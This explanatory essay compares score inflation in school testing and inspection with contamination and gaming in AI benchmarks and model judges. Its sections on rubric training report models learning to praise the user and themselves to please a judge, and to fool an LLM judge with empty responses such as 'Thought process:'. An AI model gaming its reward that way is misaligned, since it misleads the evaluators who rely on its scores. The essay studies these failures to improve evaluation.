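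| Some in the first year, more later | The first set helps put the later ones on the same scale | Takes up more of the test |
| After a few years, with pupils elsewhere taking both kinds of question | Gives a comparison free of coaching for that test | Expensive, and the other pupils may have a different curriculum or make less effort |

A state with no figures from before the coaching began can still check whether the gap between new and reused questions is larger where it would expect more coaching. In 1998 Koretz and Barron made this comparison for Kentucky's state test. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, the new questions were slightly harder, relative to the reused ones, for schools with large score gains. They found no such pattern in reading. Many of the new questions resembled old ones, so coaching may have helped with both.

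A state could in principle make the whole test unpredictable. Koretz and Béguin think this is impractical because it would require many new questions and make it hard to compare results from one year to the next.

### The New York trials

New York was a good place to test the idea because its mathematics scores were already known to be inflated. The average score on the state's eighth-grade test rose nearly seven times as much in the test's first three years as the state's NAEP average did over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner admitted that the results were misleading and promised less predictable tests. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reported three trials in grades four, seven and eight.

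The researchers compared several years of past questions to find the patterns. For instance, a standard might cover several ways of moving a shape on a grid, while the past questions tested only rotation. They took most of their audit items from other states' tests, an international test and NAEP, and adapted them where necessary.

In the first trial, the researchers put six audit items into each form of a field test, which New York State used to try out new questions. Few pupils took each form, and the results didn't count. The second trial used the real test, with many more pupils but at most four audit items for each. By the third trial, the state had lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before, to reduce score inflation. The researchers treated these new questions as the audit items. This gave them many pupils and more audit items, but they couldn't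 choose the questions.

None of the trials had a baseline from before the coaching, so the researchers compared groups of pupils. They were most interested in the "bubble" pupils, defined here as those who had scored up to three marks below proficiency a year earlier. Teachers tend to concentrate on these pupils, so the gap between scores on ordinary and audit items should have been largest for them.

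In fourth grade, the gap was larger for bubble pupils on all seven forms that gave usable results, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The trial with the newly tested standards also found a larger gap for poor pupils, but this effect was only about a third as big. In seventh grade, the gap was again larger for bubble pupils on both usable forms. In eighth grade, the first trial showed no clear pattern, and the second found a larger gap for bubble pupils on one form and no difference on the other.

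The researchers had to discard nearly half the forms because the gap between a pupil's two scores was too unreliable. A score based on four questions depends heavily on luck, and testing thousands more pupils does not make those questions more representative. Some audit items also seem to have been too similar to the ordinary ones. The eighth-grade form in the third trial failed because the ordinary questions had become harder too. This is more encouraging, since it suggests that the state had made the whole test less predictable, leaving little difference to detect.

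Coaching may not be the only explanation for the fourth-grade results, because the audit items in that grade were harder than the ordinary ones. Very strong pupils can get both kinds right and very weak pupils can get both wrong, so harder items may produce the largest gap among pupils in the middle even without coaching. The trials show that audit items can detect a pattern consistent with score inflation, but not how many points of a state's gain are due to it.

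Briggs (2010) had already argued for experiments instead, in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. An experiment could, for example, randomly assign some schools to a programme of test preparation, which would remove doubts about whether the groups were initially alike. But the researchers would still need to measure what pupils had learned, and the familiar test is unsuitable for that. Experiments and audit items therefore seem to work better together.

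Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, discuss computerised adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. Pupils see different questions, so coaching them for particular ones is harder. This protection depends on a large and varied pool of questions, because a small pool soon becomes familiar.

### Unannounced checks in English health care

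Hospitals can prepare for a predictable measurement too. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examined the targets the British government set for England's health service in the early 2000s. Ambulances had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Reported performance improved greatly, but some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of them had "corrected" their times.

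In March 2003, the British government assessed waiting times in emergency departments during a single week that hospitals knew about in advance. In a survey by the British Medical Association, many doctors said that their hospitals had brought in temporary staff or extended shifts for that week. A hospital can do this for one week, but if it doesn't know which week will be assessed, it has to keep waits short all year, as the government intended.

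Bevan and Hood recommended making the measurement less predictable, so that managers could not concentrate on exactly what would be measured. But managers can fairly object to losing money or their jobs under rules they did not know. A government could reduce this unfairness by announcing what it cares about in advance, choosing the weeks or cases at random, and publishing the method afterwards. If it checked only waiting times, however, it would still learn nothing about the quality of treatment.

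### Fresh questions for AI models

AI developers have long used a version of this remedy, the held-out set, which consists of test items kept from the developer. These items can leak, for example when a model runs on its developer's computers. An outside evaluator then has to send the questions there, and the developer may later train on them. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) mentions several defences. Test-makers can encrypt the files they publish, or add a distinctive string of text that helps developers find and remove them from training data. A more elaborate method uses encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, so a model can take a hidden test without exposing the questions.

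Repeated testing can make a held-out set less reliable even if nobody sees the questions, because developers learn from each score which version of a model did better. Organisers therefore limit submissions. ImageNet's organisers allowed two a week, and in 2015 they barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year after its researchers had used multiple accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about six months. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with Google's 4.82%.

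With 100,000 test images, an error rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good models made independent errors, the one with the best score would look about 0.19 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's lead. Versions of the same model share many errors, so the gain from luck would have been smaller. Limits on submissions therefore matter most when the leaders' scores are close.

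An evaluator can also write new questions. For arithmetic or logic, a program can generate thousands of questions and their answers by changing the numbers or names in a template. If a model has memorised that the baker in a published problem sold 48 rolls, it will fail when the baker sells 63.

But questions from a template are so alike that a model can learn the template. Putting new numbers in an old problem can reveal memorised answers, but not a model's reliance on the type of problem, just as the parallel form in the 1991 district study did not reveal the inflation. To test for that reliance, the evaluator has to change the style of the question as well, for instance by adding an irrelevant fact or asking for the price when the usual question asks for the quantity.

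Another option is to retire a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This gets rid of contaminated questions, but the new benchmark starts to become a less useful measure as soon as developers begin to work on it. In schools, changing the test also interrupts the year-to-year record of scores, because last year's pupils can't come back to take the new one. In machine learning, an evaluator can run last year's model on the new benchmark if the developer still makes that model available.

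### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's published questions correctly and 72% of a new set. The standard error of the gap is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of questions in each set.

| Questions in each set | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
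| 500 | 8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance with 500 questions in each set, but it could easily be with 100. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more questions. If the new score were 77%, the evaluator would need about 1,500 in each set for the gap to reach two standard errors.

Pairing the questions reduces the standard error by removing much of the variation that comes from some topics being harder than others. Koretz and Béguin suggest matching each audit item to an ordinary one that tests the same thing, and someone evaluating an AI model can do this by rewriting published questions one at a time. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the model gets only the published version right in 12 of them and only the rewritten version right in four. The gap is still eight points, but the standard error falls to 3.9, so the gap is now about two standard errors.

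Running the model repeatedly on the same 100 questions is less useful than adding new ones. It averages out variation between the model's attempts, but the questions may still be an unlucky sample. The New York researchers had the same problem, because they tested many pupils but gave each only four audit items. AI evaluators can add questions more easily, because a model can answer 5,000 in an afternoon, far more than a pupil can.

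### Finding a model that has not seen the old questions

A gap of three standard errors between scores on the old and new questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the new questions may be harder. The evaluator can match them to the old ones by topic, length and number of steps, and then needs to try both sets on someone who has seen neither.

People can do this job, as they did for GSM1k, but their results are an imperfect guide because a question that is easy for a person can be hard for a model, and vice versa. Another option is to use an older model whose training ended before the old questions were published. It serves the same purpose as the pupils from another district in Koretz and Béguin's fifth design.

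Suppose the older model scores 60% on the published questions and 56% on the new ones. The new set then appears to be four points harder, which leaves four points of the newer model's eight-point drop to explain. This correction also adds uncertainty. With 500 questions in each set, the remaining four points have a standard error of about 4.1 points if the two models' errors are independent. The true standard error may be lower because both models answer the same questions, but the correction still casts doubt on a result that had looked clear.

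The older model must also be good enough to show a difference in difficulty between the two sets. If it gets 3% of both right, they may look equally hard only because it fails almost every question. A developer can do better by training two copies of a model and leaving the old questions out of one copy's training data. Outsiders can do this only with models small enough for them to train.

### Testing on questions a model may have seen

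Sometimes nobody knows which test questions are new to the model. Talwar asks what an evaluator can learn when the model may have trained on every test question and the evaluator sees only its answers. The evaluator wants to know the model's accuracy on all the questions people will ask it, weighted by how often they ask each one.

Talwar proves that the evaluator can measure this accurately only if a fairly small set of questions makes up nearly all of the use. He calls such a distribution of questions amenable. Formally, for every number t there is a set of at most t questions such that a question falls outside it with probability at most a_t, where a_t approaches zero as t grows. The faster a_t shrinks, the fewer test questions the evaluator needs.

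In a collection of 4.2 billion English words from Reddit, the 10,000 most common of the 3.46 million different words accounted for nearly 93% of the total. If a program that reads text aloud pronounces those 10,000 correctly, whether or not it practised them, it will get nearly 93% or more of the words in similar text right. Talwar also imagines a transport company's chatbot, which many people will ask for the price of a monthly pass. An evaluator who removed that question because it appears all over the internet would leave out one of the most useful things to check.

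Suppose people are equally likely to ask any of a million questions, and the test contains 1,000 of them. One model can answer all million, while another has memorised the answers to the 1,000 and gets everything else wrong. Both score 100% on the test, and no analysis of their test answers can distinguish them, even though the second would answer only 0.1% of users' questions correctly.

This negative result is about what an evaluator can guarantee. Talwar makes no assumptions about the model or how its developer trained it, so the proof has to allow for a model that only memorises. Real models seldom do that. On GSM1k, even models with inflated scores could solve many new problems. Talwar also accepts that old benchmarks have often ranked models correctly, but his result is about how well a model will do in use, which is what a buyer needs to know.

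It is less clear which kinds of use suit this approach. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into just 66 tasks. But each task can include many different questions. A model asked to write cover letters, for example, may handle one applicant's letter well and another's badly.

The evaluator can do better by asking the model further questions, even without knowing their answers. Talwar uses self-correctors, a method that computer scientists developed for checking programs. Suppose the model correctly answers that 37 × 24 = 888, as given in the answer key. To find out whether the model has only memorised this answer, the evaluator picks a random number, say 15, adds it to 24, and asks for 37 × 39 and 37 × 15, which should differ by 37 × 24. A model that can multiply gives 1,443 and 555, which differ by 888. A model that has memorised only the original answer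 will probably give two numbers with a different gap. By repeating this with other random numbers, the evaluator can use an old answer key to check new questions.

Talwar shows that a few such queries help with some natural kinds of problem. The method depends on a known rule that connects the answers to different questions. Multiplication has such a rule, but no rule lets us work out what a good cover letter should say from two others.

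### When a whole topic is missing

Fresh questions are good at exposing memorised answers and coaching, and AI evaluators can use far more of them than schools can. But they don't correct measurability bias if they leave out the same things as the old questions. For example, if someone wrote 1,000 new IFEval-style instructions with different word limits and forbidden letters, the scoring program would still give full marks to a useless cover letter that followed its instructions.

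Content audit items are meant to fill such gaps, but someone has to notice the gaps first. Koretz and Béguin point out that small omissions are harder to see than repetition, which is easy to spot by comparing tests from several years. Noticing a small omission requires keeping the whole subject in mind. In New York, Koretz and colleagues compared the state's standards with NAEP's framework and, for seventh grade, with Massachusetts's standards, and found New York's substantially narrower than either.

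AI benchmarks seldom have an outside list like that for comparison. Designers of a software engineering benchmark could start from the reasons METR's maintainers gave for rejecting code, such as verbosity or disregard for the project's conventions, and write tasks in which those faults matter. But no unit test would show whether a model's code was clear enough for the next programmer to work on.

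## Human judgement and richer tasks as a remedy

People have to read code to tell whether it is clear, or an essay to tell whether it is persuasive. Evaluators who want to measure such qualities can set larger tasks and have people judge the results against written criteria. Several American states tried this in the 1990s, when many people suspected that high-stakes multiple-choice tests were inflating scores and making teaching worse. In *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability* (1996), Koretz recounts that reformers wanted tests "worth teaching to", so that preparing pupils for them would be good teaching.

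### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont built its first statewide assessment around portfolios of pupils' classwork. From the 1991–92 school year, fourth- and eighth-graders each compiled one portfolio in mathematics and one in writing. The mathematics portfolio held five to seven of the pupil's best pieces. Teachers from elsewhere scored each piece from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, four about solving the problem and three about explaining the solution.

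RAND researchers correlated the scores that two teachers gave the same portfolios. A correlation of 1 means the two agreed completely on which portfolios were better, and 0 means their scores were unrelated. Stecher's *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform* gives the correlations for total scores over four years.

| | 1991–92 | 1992–93 | 1993–94 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
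| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The improvement in mathematics followed a change in procedure. *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993) describes how the state brought all its raters to one site for five days in June 1993. Twice a day they scored pieces that already had agreed marks, then discussed where they differed, a practice British examiners call moderation. Vermont's education commissioner told Education Week (1993) that the mathematics results showed what concentrated training could do. The same procedure achieved much less in writing, perhaps because the criteria had to fit anything from a poem to a letter.

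Scoring also took so long that the state could score only 30 mathematics portfolios per grade from each of its administrative regions. In fourth grade, 83% of the regions had averages within 0.1 point of the state average of 2.2. On the more cautious of two estimates, only five of the 58 regions differed from the state average by more than chance would explain.

Raters can agree closely and still score the wrong thing. Stecher reports that fourth-graders' mathematics portfolio scores correlated about as strongly with Vermont's writing test (0.33) as with its separate mathematics test (0.35). A measure of mathematics should have correlated much more strongly with the mathematics test. One likely reason it didn't is that pupils had to write about their solutions. Nearly half of fourth-grade teachers thought that poor writing hid the mathematical ability of most of their weaker pupils.

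The portfolios were better at changing lessons than at measuring pupils. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1994), in *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, surveyed 519 mathematics teachers. In fourth grade, 83% spent more time on problem-solving techniques and 89% spent more on writing about mathematics. However, 65% spent less on computation, and 44% spent less on subjects other than mathematics and writing, so some of the time for broader mathematics lessons came from other subjects. About half the teachers thought their pupils were learning mathematics better as a result, and 9% thought they were learning it worse, but these are impressions from the half of the state's teachers who replied.

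Scoring cost at least $13 per portfolio, more than twice the usual price for a multiple-choice test. That figure excludes most of the work, since Vermont's teachers reported spending about 12 hours a month on preparation and another five on scoring. Yet more than 70% of the principals RAND interviewed in 1993 had extended portfolios to other grades or subjects, suggesting that they did not consider the effort wasted.

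### Teaching to the rubric

For *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, Stecher and Mitchell (1995) interviewed 20 Vermont fourth-grade teachers about how they taught problem solving, and found that the rubric, a written set of scoring criteria, shaped much of that teaching. One teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The seven skills that teachers mentioned most often all appeared in the rubric. Teachers also rejected otherwise useful problems because pupils' answers could not earn marks on all seven criteria.

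Some of this was an improvement, because eight of the 20 teachers struggled to say what mathematical problem solving was, and a list of its main parts gave them something definite to teach. One of the less welcome effects was that one criterion required pupils to extend a solution to a more complicated situation to get full marks, which a few teachers considered unnatural for nine-year-olds.

A quarter of the teachers gave pupils an easier version of a portfolio task beforehand. One said the class might find the most common length of their pencils on Monday, then do a similar problem on Friday. That is sensible teaching, but a rater who sees only Friday's work can't tell whether the pupil solved a new problem or repeated Monday's method. Most teachers also gave individual help. Rules about help from parents varied widely, with 71% of fourth-grade teachers forbidding outside help with any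 piece and others setting no limit.

Stecher and Mitchell relied on self-reports from a small number of teachers, so the percentages are rough. But Vermont had attached no rewards or penalties to the scores, which suggests that people work toward clear criteria even when little depends on the scores.

### Kentucky's written and performance tasks

Kentucky did attach rewards, including cash for schools that made large gains. Its assessment, which ran until 1998, combined written answers, portfolios, some multiple-choice questions and "performance events", where pupils did part of a task together. Stecher reports that teachers spent more time on problem solving and on writing for different purposes, and less on number facts, spelling and punctuation. ASCD's *What You Assess May Not Be What You Get* describes a less encouraging study by a researcher named Vitali, who found that performance assessment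 changed most teachers' methods only modestly. Teachers found it easier to narrow their lessons to fit a basic-skills test than to broaden them to fit a richer one.

In Kentucky, a reform meant to reduce the burden of testing also distorted teaching. The state had tested every subject in fourth grade, but this was too much for pupils and teachers, so it moved some of the tests, including mathematics and social studies, to fifth grade. Many fourth-grade teachers then spent more time on reading, writing and science, which were still tested in their year, and many fifth-grade teachers spent more on mathematics and social studies.

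The richer format did not prevent the inflated gains that NAEP exposed. Koretz explains that it may even have made coaching easier, because long tasks take so much time that a test can include only a few, and pupils who do well on one often do less well on another. A teacher who correctly predicts one question affects 2% of the marks on a test with 50 short questions, but 20% on a test with five long tasks.

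Pupils' own teachers scored the writing portfolios, so they could be generous. FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program* reports that audits found the accuracy of their scoring later improved enormously, though FairTest campaigns for this kind of assessment. Some evidence also suggests that high scores reflected better schools. In a study of 19 elementary schools reported by Education Week (1998), the high-scoring schools tended to be those that had put the state's teaching reforms into practice. Kentucky dropped the mathematics portfolios in its 1998–99 redesign but kept the writing portfolios in its school ratings for another decade.

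### School inspection in England

Inspectors can judge a whole school, including subjects that no test covers. Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, sends a team to watch lessons, look at pupils' books and talk to staff and children. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) defends this approach on the grounds that "things that are hard to measure are often the things that matter most."

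In 2019 Ofsted put the curriculum at the centre of its inspections. In primary schools, inspectors began to examine subjects such as history and geography in depth, although the national tests for eleven-year-olds cover only English and mathematics. This gave schools a new reason to plan those subjects carefully, but there is much less evidence on whether children learned more history. Schools also prepared for the inspectors, as they do for tests. Subject leaders shared lists of likely questions, and some schools paid consultants for mock inspections. Ofsted has had to publish lists of things it does not require, such as lesson plans in a particular format, because schools kept producing them.

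In the best-known test of agreement, two inspectors visited each school on the same day and reached the same verdict in 22 of 24 inspections, as Dickens reported in *Spielman inspection reliability study is just first step of Ofsted research push*. Schools Week's *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first* points out that all the schools already had a "good" rating, which inspectors presumed would continue. If each inspector had confirmed the rating at nine schools in ten regardless of what they saw, the pairs would still have agreed on about 20 of the 24 by chance. In an older study of single lessons, the level of agreement depended heavily on the statistic used. The grades of paired inspectors had a correlation of 0.81, but agreement on the exact grade was only 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

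The National Audit Office put the average cost of inspecting a state school at about £7,200 in 2017–18. Inspections can also do serious harm to staff. In 2023, a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to the suicide of Ruth Perry, a head teacher whose school had received the lowest of four grades. The government ended single overall grades for schools in September 2024. Its announcement, the Education Hub's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024), said that the grades weren't working for parents or schools.

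In November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards, which give separate grades in six core areas on a five-point scale. They were supposed to offer more detail than a single grade, but Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that inspectors had graded just 5% of schools as having both strengths and weaknesses. If each area independently had a one in five chance of a strong grade and a one in ten chance of a weak one, about a third of schools would have both. Real schools are more consistent than that because good leadership helps in every area. Inspectors may also form an overall impression and let it influence every grade. Ofsted could measure this effect by having different inspectors grade different areas of the same school.

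Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* that, after more than 3,000 inspections, schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. Inspectors can consult published figures on test results and absence for both areas. They may therefore be marking some schools down for their intake, though disadvantaged schools may also have more trouble recruiting good teachers. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, wants inspections to take more account of a school's circumstances. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver* that some changes could come quickly and others next September.

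### The non-test indicator in American law

The Every Student Succeeds Act adopted a cheaper remedy, requiring states since 2015 to include a non-test measure in school ratings. The measure must be comparable across the state and show real differences between schools, and the academic measures together must count for much more. These conditions favour data that schools already record. In their first plans, 36 states and the District of Columbia chose chronic absence, usually defined as the share of pupils who miss at least a tenth of the school year. Many also chose a measure of readiness for college or work, such as the share of pupils who take advanced courses or earn a vocational certificate. Only a few used surveys of pupils' opinions of their school.

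Attendance matters, since children learn little from lessons they miss, and schools already had to record it. But adding it to a rating gives nobody a reason to teach more science or art. Attendance also depends heavily on things outside school. The national rate of chronic absence rose from about 15% in 2018–19 to 28% in 2021–22, after the pandemic, without a matching decline in schools' ability to persuade children to attend. The cut-off for chronic absence, 18 days in a 180-day year, creates an incentive like the one around a pass mark. A school improves its figure by reducing one pupil's absences from 18 to 17, but not by reducing another's from 60 to 30.

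The measures of readiness for work could in principle widen what schools teach, but they are also easier to satisfy with undemanding courses. *Credentials Matter* (2019), by the education group ExcelinEd and the analysts Burning Glass, found that employers asked for fewer than one in five of the vocational certificates that pupils earned. Schools offered many of these courses before the law, so the law can't be the only cause. Kentucky and Maryland had already tried non-test measures, such as attendance and dropout rates, in the 1990s. Koretz noted that both states gave these measures less weight than test scores, and that some varied too little to have much influence.

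### Criteria for a model judge

AI developers have adopted the rubric on a much larger scale. For *HealthBench* (2025), Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and each one it meets adds or subtracts points. If someone describes a sudden, severe headache, a response might earn 10 points for telling them to seek emergency care and 5 for asking when the pain began, but lose 8 for recommending an unsafe dose of a painkiller. A response that gives the urgent advice but recommends an unsafe dose and doesn't ask when the pain began scores 2 of a possible 15 points, or 13%.

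This covers far more than an answer key could. The judge scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement with physicians, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.73 that Goldstein and colleagues found for their judge in 2026. Physicians also disagree with one another, and the judge did better than the average physician on five of the benchmark's seven themes.

Results on other work are similar. For *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI still did not think the grader was reliable enough to replace the experts. In *PaperBench* (2025), where AI agents try to reproduce machine learning research, a model judge scored 0.83 on a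 measure of accuracy against human grading. Each paper's original authors had helped break it down into hundreds of small criteria, which left less to the judge's discretion. Newer judges are probably better, but where experts disagree, no judge can agree with all of them.

Some of a judge's errors are systematic, so averaging over more questions doesn't remove them. Judges often prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues found that one model's win rate against the same opponent was 23% when it was told to be concise and 64% when it was told to be verbose. A statistical correction for length reduced the range to 42–52%. Judges can also favour answers written in a style like their own, or whichever answer comes first. Evaluators can correct for the order by asking twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *No Free Labels* (2025), by Michael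 Krumdick and colleagues, found that judges agreed less with human experts on questions the judges could not answer correctly themselves. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person improved agreement considerably.

### Training a model on the criteria

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without an answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI found that a model trained this way scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single overall mark. But HealthBench also uses a rubric and a model judge, so part of that gain could come from the model learning what such judges reward.

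Models do learn to please the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang and colleagues trained a model on thousands of rubrics and noticed that it had begun to open its responses by praising the user's question and end them by praising its own answer. They wrote another rubric to penalise both habits. The training still improved the model at open-ended tasks overall, just as Vermont's teachers had become better at teaching problem solving.

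In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues describe training a model on problems with known answers, using another model to judge whether each response matched the known answer. The responses shrank to a phrase such as "Thought process:" with no solution after it, and the judge kept marking them correct. Other judges, including leading commercial models of the time, sometimes accepted a single colon. Retraining a judge on examples of these empty responses almost eliminated the error, but the researchers had to discover the trick first.

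A program that checks the final answer would always have rejected a colon submitted as an answer. Moving from automatic scoring to judgement therefore lets an evaluator reward a wider range of work, but it also adds new ways to earn the reward without doing the task.

### Expert graders and field trials

Human experts are harder to fool in such crude ways. Maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, and the Remote Labor Index also relies on expert judgement. But experts are slow. In GDPval, one comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, and grading a single attempt at a PaperBench paper took tens of hours.

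Even an expert who reads a model's answer can't see what a user will do with it. A field trial compares what happens when people have an AI tool and when they don't. In 2025 METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly allowing AI on about half of the tasks. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

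When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers from the original group appeared to be 18% faster with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR announced in February 2026 that it would change the design, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. AI probably helped a lot on these tasks, so the trial may have understated the benefit.

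A benchmark that scores only a model's own answers can miss problems that arise when people use the model, as a medical trial showed. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek help. They report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) that language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored good suggestions. The participants were acting out scenarios and the models were from 2024, so today's figures would probably differ.

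Outcomes can also be too rare to measure well. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a collaboration with OpenAI, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial would need roughly 25,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The study therefore provided firmer evidence about physicians' judgements of the records than about patients' health.

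### Cost, agreement and gaming in the two fields

| Method | Cost | Agreement | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont mathematics portfolio | At least $13 each in the early 1990s, plus teachers' time | Correlation of 0.53 to 0.89 | Easier practice tasks, outside help |
| English school inspection | About £7,200 | 22 of 24 pairs | Rehearsals, paperwork for inspectors |
| Model judge (PaperBench) | About $66 per attempt | 0.83, where 1 is perfect | Length, flattery, empty phrases |
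| Expert comparison (GDPval) | Over an hour of an expert's time | 71% between experts | Attractive presentation |
| Field trial (METR, 2025) | About $300 in pay per task | No rater, since programmers record their time | Choice of tasks and participants |

The agreement figures use different statistics, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that neither field has made human judgement as consistent as scoring with an answer key.

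The difference in cost between human and model graders depends on how much there is to read. A model grading a PaperBench attempt checks about 400 criteria, at roughly 16 cents each. Vermont's $13 per portfolio covered between 35 and 49 scores, or 27 to 37 cents each, unadjusted for inflation. A teacher's score therefore cost about twice as much as a model's check, though the teacher was reading a child's page of mathematics and the model was examining a research project. Human grading becomes very expensive when the work is long or the judge must be a specialist. People also can't mark a million answers overnight, as training a model on a rubric may require.

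Human raters and automated judges also differ in how well they resist gaming, for the same reason. Vermont's teachers adapted to their rubric over years, and a rater would have noticed an absurd portfolio. A model in training can make millions of attempts in a few days, and an automated judge with a weakness will keep rewarding outputs that exploit it until somebody checks.

### Moderating a model judge

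Just as Vermont's raters recalibrated twice a day, a developer can regularly pause training to have experts mark a sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores. The sample should come from the newest version of the model, and especially from the answers that the judge scored highest. Agreement between the experts and the judge on an earlier model's answers is weak evidence that the judge is still accurate, because that model had not yet learned which answers the judge scores highly.

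Suppose experts check 200 answers that the judge passed before training and reject 10% of them, then check another 200 that it passed after training and reject 25%. The increase of 15 points has a standard error of 3.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's scores might have risen throughout training. A few hundred expert judgements can therefore reveal a problem in a training run that used millions of automated ones, although they won't reliably catch a fault that affects one answer in a thousand.

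If the rejected answers share a fault, such as giving a dose without asking about other medicines, the developer can add a criterion for it. The model will then learn to meet that criterion too, perhaps by asking about other medicines when someone wants advice on a sprained ankle. Developers can train on some criteria and keep others for checking, a protection that Vermont lacked. As Koretz points out, a test can improve teaching only if teachers know what is in it, so states could not keep their criteria secret. Like any held-out set, the held-back criteria become less useful as the developer acts on the results, which the developer will want to do if they reveal a serious fault.

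## Changing the stakes, the weights and who controls the test

States can't keep their scoring criteria secret because they use the same test to show teachers what to teach and to show the public how much pupils have learned. Some reformers would therefore leave the style of the questions to others and change the consequences that depend on the answers, or who decides those consequences.

### One test to measure and another to reward

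The questions that states repeat to compare results from year to year are also the easiest to drill. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, notes that a test often repeats 20% or more of the previous year's questions. Suppose a teacher drills her class on last year's paper, and ten of its questions reappear on this year's 50-question test. Pupils who would otherwise have scored 60% get all ten repeated questions right and 60% of the other 40, which raises their score to 68%.

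Neal, an economist, concludes that one test can't do well at both tracking achievement and deciding teachers' rewards, because comparing years requires familiar questions, which aren't safe to use for rewarding teachers. He proposes a low-stakes test with repeated questions to track achievement, and a separate test to decide rewards. The second test would change its questions and formats every year, and nobody would compare its results across years.

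Neal's most striking evidence comes from the regulation section of the American exam for certified public accountants, which kept roughly the same content from 2005 to 2011. Its pass rate rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while firms sold courses that taught candidates how to handle the exam's format. In 2011 the examiners changed the format, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in a year before partly recovering. The examiners held that a rising pass rate "simply means that candidates are better prepared". Neal thinks the candidates had prepared partly for the format. Other explanations for the drop are possible, since some candidates may have hurried to take the old version, and an unfamiliar screen can slow down a competent accountant.

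Neal thinks such coaching does little harm to a licensing exam. If nearly everyone takes a course, the people who know the most accounting still tend to get the highest scores, and each candidate pays for the course only once. In schools the waste recurs in every class, every year, and it defeats the purpose of the rewards, which is to make teachers teach well.

Questions that nobody has tried out would measure each pupil less reliably. That matters less for rewarding teachers, because their results are averaged over many pupils. But Neal argues from how the two-test system is designed and does not report a trial of it.

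### Pay by rank among matched pupils

If this year's test isn't comparable with last year's, a school board can't pay teachers for a rise in scores, but it can still pay them for doing better than other teachers that year. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes that the board group each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in similar classes. At the end of the year, all pupils take a new test, and each gets a percentile within their group. A teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of her pupils' percentiles.

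Suppose a teacher has three pupils, who finish ahead of 75%, 40% and 60% of their matched pupils. Her total is 0.75 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.75. In effect, the board compares each pupil with every matched pupil and pays the teacher for the share of comparisons her pupils win.

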